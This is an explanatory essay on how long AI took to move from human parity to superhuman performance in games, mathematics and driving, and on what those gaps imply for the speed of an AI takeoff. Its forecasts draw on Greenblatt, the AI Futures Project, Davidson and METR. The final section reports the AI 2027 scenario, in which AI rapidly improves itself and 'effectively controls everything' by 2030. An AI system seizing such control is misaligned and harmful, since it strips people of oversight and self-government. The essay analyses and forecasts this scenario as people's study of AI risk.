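Chess games are as easy to score as Go games, yet the gap in chess was about 12 times as long. Chess programmers of the time could use results to test their changes, but they wrote the evaluation function by hand. Automatic scoring shortens a gap much more when the program itself can learn from the scores.

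Developers also have to train on the scores. Epoch AI found that progress sped up with reasoning models on three measures concentrated in mathematics and programming, but not on a fourth, WeirdML, which a computer also scores. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on such restricted conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier data and could have missed a speed-up.

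Redwood Research estimates that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times as long when the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. Easy checking helps in training and also during the work, because the AI can write tests and correct its program until it passes them. A commenter said that AI also does well because many of these tasks split into small pieces that a large team of newcomers could also do one at a time. If so, the 20-fold difference overstates the effect of easy checking.

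AI also improves at tasks that are hard to check. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave one such task, reproducing a piece of research, to 12 models released over three years. The models improved steadily, but judging each attempt only as useful or useless would have hidden most of the progress. This was only one task, and progress on others may be slower. Redwood Research thinks that AI's judgement depends mostly on initial training on large amounts of text, where progress is perhaps two to three times slower than in AI overall.

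### Better methods and more computing power

Go programs improved much faster once they used neural networks. In a chart by Silver and Hassabis, the older program Crazy Stone has a rating of about 1,900, some 1,200 points below the first AlphaGo. Later gains also came largely from design. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* compared four network designs trained on the same games. A newer type of network added over 600 points, and combining the separate move and value networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master used both changes, and their combined gain is about equal to its lead over AlphaGo Lee.

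Better methods also closed the gaps in no-limit poker and Stratego. The poker program Libratus gained most from recalculating its strategy during play, and the Stratego program Ataraxos cost far less to train than the program it improved on.

In chess, by contrast, the switch to neural networks came too late to affect the gap, and it improved play less. The forum thread's figures from one rating list show the best engine gaining 125 points in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network, compared with 46 the year before. Engines already evaluated positions well by then, so there was probably less to gain. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30% to 50% of progress in chess to computing power and the rest to better algorithms.

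A major advance in method does not guarantee that parity is close, either. AlexNet cut the best ImageNet error rate sharply in 2012, but AI took another eight years to match a well-trained person.

### Learning from results instead of from people

Silver and colleagues report that a Go program that taught itself needed less than 24 hours of training to beat one that only copied human moves, and it ended up stronger. The copying program was still better at predicting professionals' moves. Programs for labelling photographs and translating text have learned largely from human labels and translations, and none has a clear lead over the best people.

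Three cases show that human examples are less of a barrier than this suggests. AlphaGo Master started with human games and still became far stronger than every professional. Chess engines surpassed every human using evaluation functions that people wrote. Machine translations outscored the human reference in nine of 15 language pairs in 2025, perhaps because a system that learns from many translators doesn't have to repeat any one translator's mistakes. Human examples seem to limit a program most when it does no more than imitate them.

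### Whether anyone keeps working on it

The StarCraft II gap has no end date because DeepMind stopped work on the game. Chess developers, however, kept improving their engines long after people had stopped being serious opponents. According to the forum thread *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, Stockfish at one stage gained about ten rating points a month, once its developers had a good system for testing changes. That is more than twice the long-run rate for chess engines.

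Continued investment does not guarantee a short gap. Driverless cars took 16 years to go from the first desert race to public rides, despite heavy spending. Companies have brought hundreds of radiology programs to market, and none is clearly superhuman.

### Ceilings in tests and labels

A ceiling in a test, such as the Olympiad's maximum score or the label errors in ImageNet, can hide a lead AI already has, though it does not slow AI. The newsletter One Useful Thing points out that test scores are also uncalibrated, so going from 84% to 85% may be much harder than going from 40% to 41%. Open problems in mathematics have no maximum score, which is one reason there is a possible date for superhuman proofs but not for superhuman Olympiad performance.

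Some tasks limit how good performance can get. Perfect play by both sides in draughts leads to a draw, and a driver can't have fewer than zero crashes. But a task can have more room above human level than people expect. Perfect play in chess may also lead to a draw, yet engines kept gaining rating points for at least 14 years after they passed Kasparov's peak rating.

### Rare cases and changed conditions

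METR's mid-2025 estimates of doubling times imply that a tenfold improvement would take about ten months on mathematics contest questions and five and a half years in Tesla's self-driving software, though METR measured the two differently.

Progress in driving has been slow partly because the remaining failures are rare and varied. A Go program can play millions of games in a few days, but a driverless car may travel a huge distance before it encounters a particular kind of accident. Conditions also vary from place to place, which is why some X-ray programs did worse at new hospitals.

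Go does not fit this explanation perfectly, since KataGo still lost to the ring attack after playing a vast number of games against itself. Waymo is an exception in the other direction, because its cars took three years or less to go from about as safe as average drivers to clearly safer. Rare cases slowed Waymo much more before parity than after it, although Waymo also made the task easier by choosing where its cars drive.

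### What delays only use

AI can be good at a task and still not replace the people who do it, because their jobs include other tasks. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scored 17,893 tasks in 894 occupations by how well reinforcement learning could train AI to do them. Tasks that failed a test of physical feasibility scored zero. Only 47 occupations scored zero overall, but most occupations combine physical and non-physical tasks, so AI could learn only part of the job. Real work is also less tidy than a benchmark, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that AI did much worse on messier, less structured tasks.

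Reliability takes longer still. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which used workers' ratings of AI output on labour-market tasks, found that failure rates halved about every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, going from one failure in five to one in 50 would take seven to nine years. Throughout the period studied, AI could achieve an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about five minutes.

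*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats checking AI's work as a separate hurdle, so AI must produce the output cheaply and a person must also be able to verify it at a reasonable cost. A programmer learns of a compiler error almost at once, but a company may wait years to find out whether a business strategy was right. AI therefore learns hard-to-check work more slowly, and users have to spend more to find its mistakes.

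Law and liability matter in radiology, but they explain other delays poorly. No licensing rule requires AI companies to have people choose research projects. Waymo opened its service to the public in 2020, about three years before there was good evidence that its cars were safer than average drivers.

The table has no example of the law holding back a clearly superhuman AI, because AI has reached that level only in games and possibly mathematics, where nobody needs permission to use it. Legal limits could also slow AI's improvement in some fields. A ban on driverless taxis would deprive their developers of experience with rare situations, while a ban on chess programs in tournaments has almost no effect on their development.

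### Placing people on a single scale of AI ability

Instead of comparing AI and people one task at a time, some researchers have tried to place both on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50% on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method.

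General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to this scale by treating each group as another model.

| Group | Ability score | When AI passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled people from outside the field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Specialists | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

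These dates imply a steady gain of a little over 0.8 points a year. Top performers are two points above specialists, twice the distance between the lower groups, so the last step takes twice as long. The forecast has a 95% confidence interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but the interval excludes uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale.

That uncertainty is large because most groups have only two to four scores. The top-performer group has two, one from the best player on the image benchmark GeoBench and one from a three-time Olympiad gold medallist on school contest problems. AI had already passed the medallist by 2024, so the group's high position probably depends mainly on the GeoBench player. October 2027 is too late for mathematics, at least, given what AI proved in 2026.

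Using a single scale also requires assuming that tests which are hard for people are hard for AI. The lab had to remove eight benchmarks, mostly common-sense tests that people find easy and AI found hard. With them included, average people ranked above specialists, because researchers had given the easy tests mostly to average people.

A later version of the analysis, from August 2026, uses four scales.

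| Ability | Position of the best AI models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | |
| Long tasks as an agent | About level with skilled non-specialists | Above committees of specialists by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below specialists | Level with specialists by spring 2027, above top performers by mid-2028 |
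| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody had run them on current models | |

The result for scientific knowledge mostly reflects how much AI can recall. People with a relevant doctorate scored 43% on one of the chemistry tests, which covers far more than any one person studies.

This version describes AI's uneven abilities better, but only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that specialists are at least as good as non-specialists at every skill. Even then, four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently, which moved the forecasts by months or years. The researchers also reclassified the Olympiad medallist as a specialist, and a label that can change so easily is a weak basis for predicting when AI will pass the best people.

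### Which cases get recorded

The best-documented cases are not a random sample of human work. In 2015, Grace warned that chess, Go, poker and backgammon were similar enough that they could all be exceptions, and that other fields were harder to measure. Modern benchmarks have the same problem. Wei notes that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four conditions for easy checking, and that benchmarks that don't meet them would struggle to become popular.

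METR also suspects that researchers tend to publish benchmarks in fields where they expect rapid progress. It notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely mainly on skills that hardly appear in the benchmarks it studied. These biases all make short gaps look more typical than they are.

Lists of problems that people drew up before AI could solve them make it harder to pick only successes, because they also show which problems AI has not solved. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) checked five such lists in mathematics. By mid-August, people using AI had solved the Jacobian conjecture from Stephen Smale's list, and one problem and half of another from Ben Green's list of 100. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, both on the Millennium list, followed within months. However, these lists cover only questions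 with a definite answer.

The dates of the cases also make it hard to separate the causes. The chess gap began in 1997, the Go gap in 2016 and the gap for mathematical proofs in 2026, and each was shorter than the one before. Automatic scoring and learning from results may explain this, but over the same years computers also became much faster and AI research attracted far more money. Six dated gaps are too few to show how much each change contributed. All six are for work that can be scored without human judges or real-world outcomes, so they are weak evidence about how long AI would take to pull ahead of the best managers, nurses or scientists.

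## What the gaps imply for the speed of an AI takeoff

In an AI takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level general ability to far beyond it. If this took as long as the dated gaps between parity and clearly superhuman performance, it would take between ten weeks and ten years. People who expect a faster takeoff argue mainly that AI can do the research that produces its successor, which no chess or Go program could do. People who expect a slower one reply that this research needs experiments, which take computers and time.

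### Fast, moderate and slow

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The categories reflect how much people could do during a takeoff. In a slow one, governments could pass laws, see how they worked and amend them, while a fast one would be over before most people had heard of it.

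All the dated gaps in games and mathematics were moderate by this definition. Forecasters now use terms like "fast" and "moderate" more loosely. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes a takeoff of under a year as fast, though Bostrom would have called it moderate.

The start and end of a takeoff are also hard to define. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, gives the classic definition as the time from AGI to superintelligence, but finds both terms imprecise and prefers to measure effects on the world. Suppose AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the earlier human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. Cotra suspects that many people who are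 not very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to change the physical world. AI's abilities could therefore grow quickly during a takeoff long before they have large physical effects.

### Is the human range narrow?

The best-known argument for a very quick passage through the human range comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. As Slate Star Codex summarises it, the distance from an ordinary person to Einstein is trivial compared with the distance from a mouse to a chimpanzee by any objective measure, such as the number of neurons or the amount of evolution required. People tend to picture the four as roughly evenly spaced. An AI that improved steadily by such a measure would spend decades below human level and then pass everyone almost at once. If it reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030, it might match an ordinary person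 on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

Grace replied that chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner level to beating Kasparov. Backgammon took about two decades, and in 2015 translation and driving also seemed to be improving gradually.

Grace also had an explanation for how nearly identical brains could perform so differently. Every generation adds harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only slowly, so everyone carries some. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it work worse, however hard it would be to design a better machine. Similarly, mutations can make people's abilities vary widely, however hard it is to improve on the brain.

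Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and tried in 2017 to reconcile it with Grace's data. Mutations did not seem to him a sufficient explanation, because they don't account for the much larger difference between mice and people. Another possible explanation was that the human range in chess is unusually wide because brains did not evolve to play it, so a weak player uses only a tiny part of the brain's power. But brains did evolve to recognise objects and steer around them, and driverless cars had also spent years between the worst and best human drivers in ability.

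Alexander also considered that a machine might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, which would keep its overall score within the human range for a long time. But Alexander thought it odd that the average would land there so often.

The last possibility was that the human range really is wide. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450. Chimpanzee brains measure 275 to 500, so the smallest human brain in the sample was 550 larger than the largest chimpanzee brain. The spread among humans and the gap between the species are similar enough to make Yudkowsky's picture doubtful, although brain size is a crude measure of intelligence.

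Alexander thought this explanation fitted the data best and drew two opposite conclusions from it. AI that improved steadily would take a long time to cross such a wide range. But if evolution stretched intelligence that far so quickly, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

### What the cases support

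No case in the record was nearly as fast as Yudkowsky's single day. Chess programs gained about 1,300 rating points between the level of an average tournament player and Kasparov's peak. By 2023 the best engine on the Swedish list was only about 730 points above the highest human rating ever, so programs gained more points within the human range than they have since passing it. AI also took years to cross the human range in Go and in programming contests.

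The cases do not show that crossing the range must take decades, though. Yudkowsky's claim is about how wide that range is, while Grace's evidence is about how long AI took to cross it, which also depends on how fast AI improves. If chess programs had improved as fast as AlphaGo did in 2016, Grace's record would have been much closer to Yudkowsky's prediction.

Alexander's idea about mixed abilities has held up best. In 2026 Claude, guided by a mathematician, proved the Riemann hypothesis, yet METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests useful. This unevenness matters for takeoff because AI reaches human level in general only when its weakest important skill does. By then most of its other skills may be far beyond any person's, so the remaining gap could be short even if each skill took many years to develop.

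### From narrow tasks to general ability

Grace thought that narrow tasks were reasonable evidence about general ability. If many skills each move gradually through the human range at different times, their combination should too. There is also no obvious reason for a more general method to improve faster.

This works if the value of the skills simply adds up. It doesn't work for a job that needs all of them. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of a project almost instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Then

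speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f*)

When 50% of the work is automated, the project goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. A modest improvement in the last few skills can therefore cause a sudden rise in output, even if every skill improves gradually. The same formula explains why very capable AI may have little effect for a long time, since people still limit the pace until nearly everything is automated.

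Narrow cases are also more informative about some parts of AI research than others. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) reasons from AI's progress in mathematics and other fields where answers are easy to check. Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, said early in 2026 that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but by November expected it no later than 2030. Patel now believes AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months.

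The comparison is good for the parts of AI research with a clear score, such as making a training program run faster, but much less certain for choosing what to study. In mathematics, AI still has no parity date for that skill, and all six dated parity gaps are for tasks that a computer can score. Patel's argument holds only if judgement improves along with the checkable skills, or if AI research can be done with little judgement.

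### How AI research differs from games

Deep Blue's victory did nothing to speed up the programming of later chess engines, but an AI that can do AI research helps build its successor, which can then do the research better. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three such loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or help manufacture more chips. The software loop could run fastest because it needs no new factories. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled suggests that this loop has begun.

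General AI may also gain more from extra computing power than chess programs did. Grace made a rough estimate from human brains in 2015:

1. Brain size varies between people by about 10% (one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread). A brain twice the usual size would be about seven standard deviations above average.
2. Brain size has a correlation of about one-third with intelligence, so doubling it should raise intelligence by about two standard deviations.
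3. If intelligence explains half the variation in chess skill, that is worth about 300 Elo points.

Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 rating points from each doubling of hardware. Grace calls each of the correlations problematic, and a correlation across people doesn't show what enlarging a brain would do. Still, the estimate shows why chess could be a poor guide to systems that learn.

Other differences would make progress slower in AI research than in Go. The rules of Go never change, and AlphaGo Zero learned the result of each game immediately. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers have to train a model with it, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Extra researchers, human or AI, cannot remove the wait for training to finish, and they have to share a limited number of computers.

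### Greenblatt's estimate

Forecasting how far AI would surpass people requires a measure that continues past the best of them. Ryan Greenblatt proposed one in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025). Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI by about 1.2 standard deviations of skill within a profession and allows three times as many copies to run, each 1.25 times as fast.

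In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. Finding someone six standard deviations above it would mean searching that profession on about 500 Earths, and finding someone seven above would mean searching about 400,000.

Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 comes from several comparisons, which disagree.

| Evidence | Standard deviations per tenfold increase |
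|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that people take | About 1 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 in programming and mathematics contests | About 1 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | Perhaps 2 to 6 |
| AlphaGo Zero during training | Perhaps 2 to 4, or closer to 1 without search |

GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on a college entrance test to 1.4 on the verbal part of a test for graduate students. OpenAI did not publish exact training figures for most of these models, so the increases in effective compute are partly guesses. Greenblatt describes the estimate as "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

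Effective compute now grows about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 tenfold increases, so AI should gain about 1.4 standard deviations a year. At that rate, it would take three and a half years to cover the five standard deviations between the median person and the best. In programming contests, which are not part of Greenblatt's data, AI took almost exactly that long to go from the level of the median entrant to that of the best student teams. This supports the estimate, but the match may be partly luck, because those teams did not include the best individual programmers and the median entrant was already a practised amateur.

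### Three standard deviations beyond the best human

Suppose AI has just drawn level with the best person in a profession. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, going three further takes 2.5 tenfold increases, or about 300 times as much effective compute. The time this takes depends on how fast effective compute grows:

years = required lead / (1.2 × tenfold increases per year)

Greenblatt gives a recent rate of 1.2 tenfold increases a year. Greenblatt's median forecast for the first year after AI fully automates AI research is six, which would be about five years of progress at the recent rate. Greenblatt counts AI research as fully automated when removing all but a handful of the human researchers would slow progress by less than 5%.

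| Lead over the best human | Tenfold increases needed | Time at 1.2 a year | Time at 6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 standard deviations | 1.1 | 11 months | 2 months |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.5 | 2 years 1 month | 5 months |
| 10 standard deviations | 8.3 | 7 years | 17 months |

By Grace's figure of about 300 Elo points per standard deviation, the first row equals a 400-point lead in chess, which is roughly the threshold for clearly superhuman play. At the recent rate of progress, the gap between human parity and clearly superhuman performance would be close to the ten months recorded in Go. The last row assumes that the faster rate continues into a second year, which Greenblatt does not forecast.

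Greenblatt also thinks the measure probably overstates progress near the top of the human range, given how long AI has taken to get through that part in the past. An alternative is to assume that each tenfold increase moves AI up 20-fold in the ranking of professionals, for example from 2,000th to 100th. Getting three standard deviations beyond the best person would then take nearly seven tenfold increases instead of 2.5, which means close to six years at the recent rate or 14 months at the faster one. Greenblatt thinks this assumption makes progress above human level too slow, because the best Go program that developers could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

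Even if the measure is right, extra skill may help less in some fields than in others. The best AI researchers achieve much more than typical ones, so there is no sign that extra skill stops helping within the human range. But six standard deviations above the best person is a larger gap than the one between the median person and the best, and nobody has evidence about how much extra skill helps at that level.

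### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project defines an AI as superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. In a profession of two million people, such an AI would be ten standard deviations above the best person (the last row of the table above).

This is a far higher standard than the 10% line in chess, and it depends heavily on who counts as a professional. If the median is a grandmaster rated 2500, a superintelligent chess program would need a rating of about 3650, and the best engine on the Swedish list had reached 3610 by 2023. If the median is instead an average tournament player rated 1500, the program would need about 5650. No engine has come close to that rating, and it may be impossible to reach if perfect play leads to a draw. The AI Futures Project imagines that everyone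 who takes the main US college entrance test trains for the profession, so its median is probably well below that of actual professionals.

Its model divides the journey into three stages:

1. **Coding.** AI becomes able to replace all of a company's programmers, a level the model calls an automated coder.
2. **Research taste.** AI matches the best human researcher at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Human researchers are then obsolete.
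3. **Self-improvement.** AI continues to improve itself until it is superintelligent or approaches some limit.

Research taste matters most to the speed of the takeoff. The December 2025 version of the model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. If the pattern continued that far, an AI whose lead over the top researcher was twice that researcher's lead over the median would get about 14 times as much from each experiment as the top researcher. A reader who had discussed the model with its developers wrote that they had "no idea" whether the pattern would continue that far.

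Better taste produces better AI, which has better taste, but each further improvement also becomes harder to find. The model compares these two effects by asking how long successive doublings of research speed take. If the first takes time *T* and each later one takes *b* times as long as the one before, then

time for *n* doublings = *T* × (1 − *b*^*n*) / (1 − *b*)

If the first doubling takes six months and *b* = 0.7, five doublings take 17 months, and even an unlimited number would take no more than 20. The project assumed a value close to 0.7 in an earlier model. With *b* = 1.2, five doublings take almost four years. The December 2025 model's median *b* is 1.2 if only taste improves, but in 38% of its simulations each doubling is quicker than the last. Growth in computing power speeds up the takeoff in either case.

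The same reader reports that the model's median time from automated coding to superintelligence was about five years. The forecasters relied as much on judgement as on the model and expected a much shorter time, with medians of two years for Eli Lifland and 1.5 for Daniel Kokotajlo. Lifland raised the chance of a takeoff under three years from the model's 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip production and the wider economy.

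The range around these estimates is wide. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland puts the 80th percentile at about ten years. His median from automated coding to AI that matches the top experts at nearly everything is about 1.25 years. That leaves about nine months from there to superintelligence, although medians do not subtract exactly. This last period is the closest equivalent to a parity gap in general ability, and it is about as long as the gap in Go, even though superintelligence is much harder to reach than superhuman Go.

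### The 2026 updates

The forecasts have since changed considerably. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave median dates for automated coding of January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Halstead. The update also made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model, because the model had left out the time needed to train a new AI with each improved method.

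Three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They assumed in both forecasts that nobody would deliberately slow development by much. Their simpler methods gave arrival dates for the AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a date as early as February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate of the speed-up.

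The direction of the change is easy to justify, because the speed-up they inferred from METR's report was much larger than they had expected. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. But the model did so badly over three months that its forecasts for the next few years deserve limited trust, and the new forecasts rely on a report whose most informative evidence METR could not publish. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

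### Davidson, Cotra and the surveys

Earlier forecasts mostly asked when AI would reach human level. The table gives those that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Milestone | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988, revised 1999 | AGI | 2010, then 2040 |
| Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg | About 2000 | AGI | Late 2020s |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution | 2050 |
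| Tom Davidson | 2023 | AGI | 2040 |
| Survey of AI academics | 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
| Same survey | 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation | 2116 |

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and when developers could afford it. Davidson started from a similar estimate but added the effect of AI on AI research. Davidson's model splits software and chip research into many tasks. It measures takeoff by how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of these tasks to automating all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, effective compute grows faster, so AI automates the rest sooner. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed, and with updated figures the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

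Davidson's more recent work on self-improving software differs from the AI Futures Project mainly in what drives the last stage. Davidson relies on how quickly developers have learned to get the same performance from less computing power, while the AI Futures Project relies on how quickly research taste improves, for which there is much less data. The central question for both is whether each round of improvement comes sooner than the last.

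Davidson and Cotra have both shifted towards an earlier and faster takeoff. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. Cotra wrote in November that naively extrapolating the current acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

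The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its two milestones sound almost equivalent, yet the respondents' median dates for them were 69 years apart. The answers also changed a lot when the organisers asked how likely a milestone was by a given year, instead of asking for the year by which it would reach a given probability. Most of the academics had probably not thought much about the question, so their late dates are a poor reason to expect a slow takeoff.

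### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

A better argument for scepticism is that experiments need computing power. If an AI company could get unlimited programming work for free but had no more computers than before, it would have its programs at once but would still have to wait for machines to run them. How much automating all the programming would speed up research is perhaps the least certain number in the debate. The developers' 90% range in the December 2025 model is 2 to 201 times.

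Better judgement could relax the limit, since a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) examines whether AI will acquire that judgement quickly, using a variant of the AI Futures model built to treat two kinds of judgement separately. One is knowing which small experiments will also work at scale, and AI can learn this from results. The other is knowing whether a measured improvement is really valuable, which is hard to check.

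In this model, if both improve by three standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI surpasses top experts in June 2027. If judgement improves by only half a standard deviation, a severe bottleneck, the date moves 20 months later, to February 2029. Both rates are assumptions, and the fast one is twice the rate implied by Greenblatt's estimate.

Diminishing returns could matter more, because they might prevent the feedback from building up at all. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. That is useful evidence about a company working about twice as fast as before, but it cannot rule out limits that would appear only at ten or twenty times the old speed, when the easy ideas would run out much sooner.

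The forecasters have made some allowance for unforeseen obstacles. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead gave a 25% chance that unforeseen sequential steps would make the passage from automated coding to top-expert AI last at least six months. Halstead also shortened the slowest takeoffs because the model omits AI's help in designing and making chips, which would make takeoffs longer than five years unlikely. Unknown bottlenecks are therefore a good reason to doubt a takeoff of days or weeks, but less reason to expect one that lasts decades.

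### Would slow adoption slow a takeoff?

AI can take a long time to change a profession even after it matches specialists at some of the work, as radiology shows. Approval, insurance, differences between hospitals and radiologists' other duties all cause delays. Few of these obstacles would apply to an AI company that uses its own models for research. It needs no outside approval to give an agent a programming task, it already has the computers, and its staff can try a new model on the day it is ready.

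Outside adoption still matters in some ways. Sales help pay for computers, and a company may need experience from the rest of the economy to improve its AI at anything beyond programming and mathematics. ronbodkin cites an argument that most of the data for superintelligence in other fields will come only from using AI in those fields. If that is right, a company could automate its own research quickly and still have to wait for hospitals, courts and factories to use its AI before it surpassed the best doctors, lawyers and engineers.

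The argument is strongest for skills that people learn only on the job, such as managing a hospital ward, and weaker for AI research, where the company produces its own data. Slow adoption could therefore delay AI that is superhuman at everything but not AI that is superhuman at AI research.

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, separates gains in AI capability from their effects on the wider economy. Lifland told AXRP that in the scenario, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence in about a year, within a company. The rapid construction of robots and factories starts the year after, and AI effectively controls everything only by 2030. In a takeoff like that, the number of radiologists at work would be a very poor measure of AI's capabilities.
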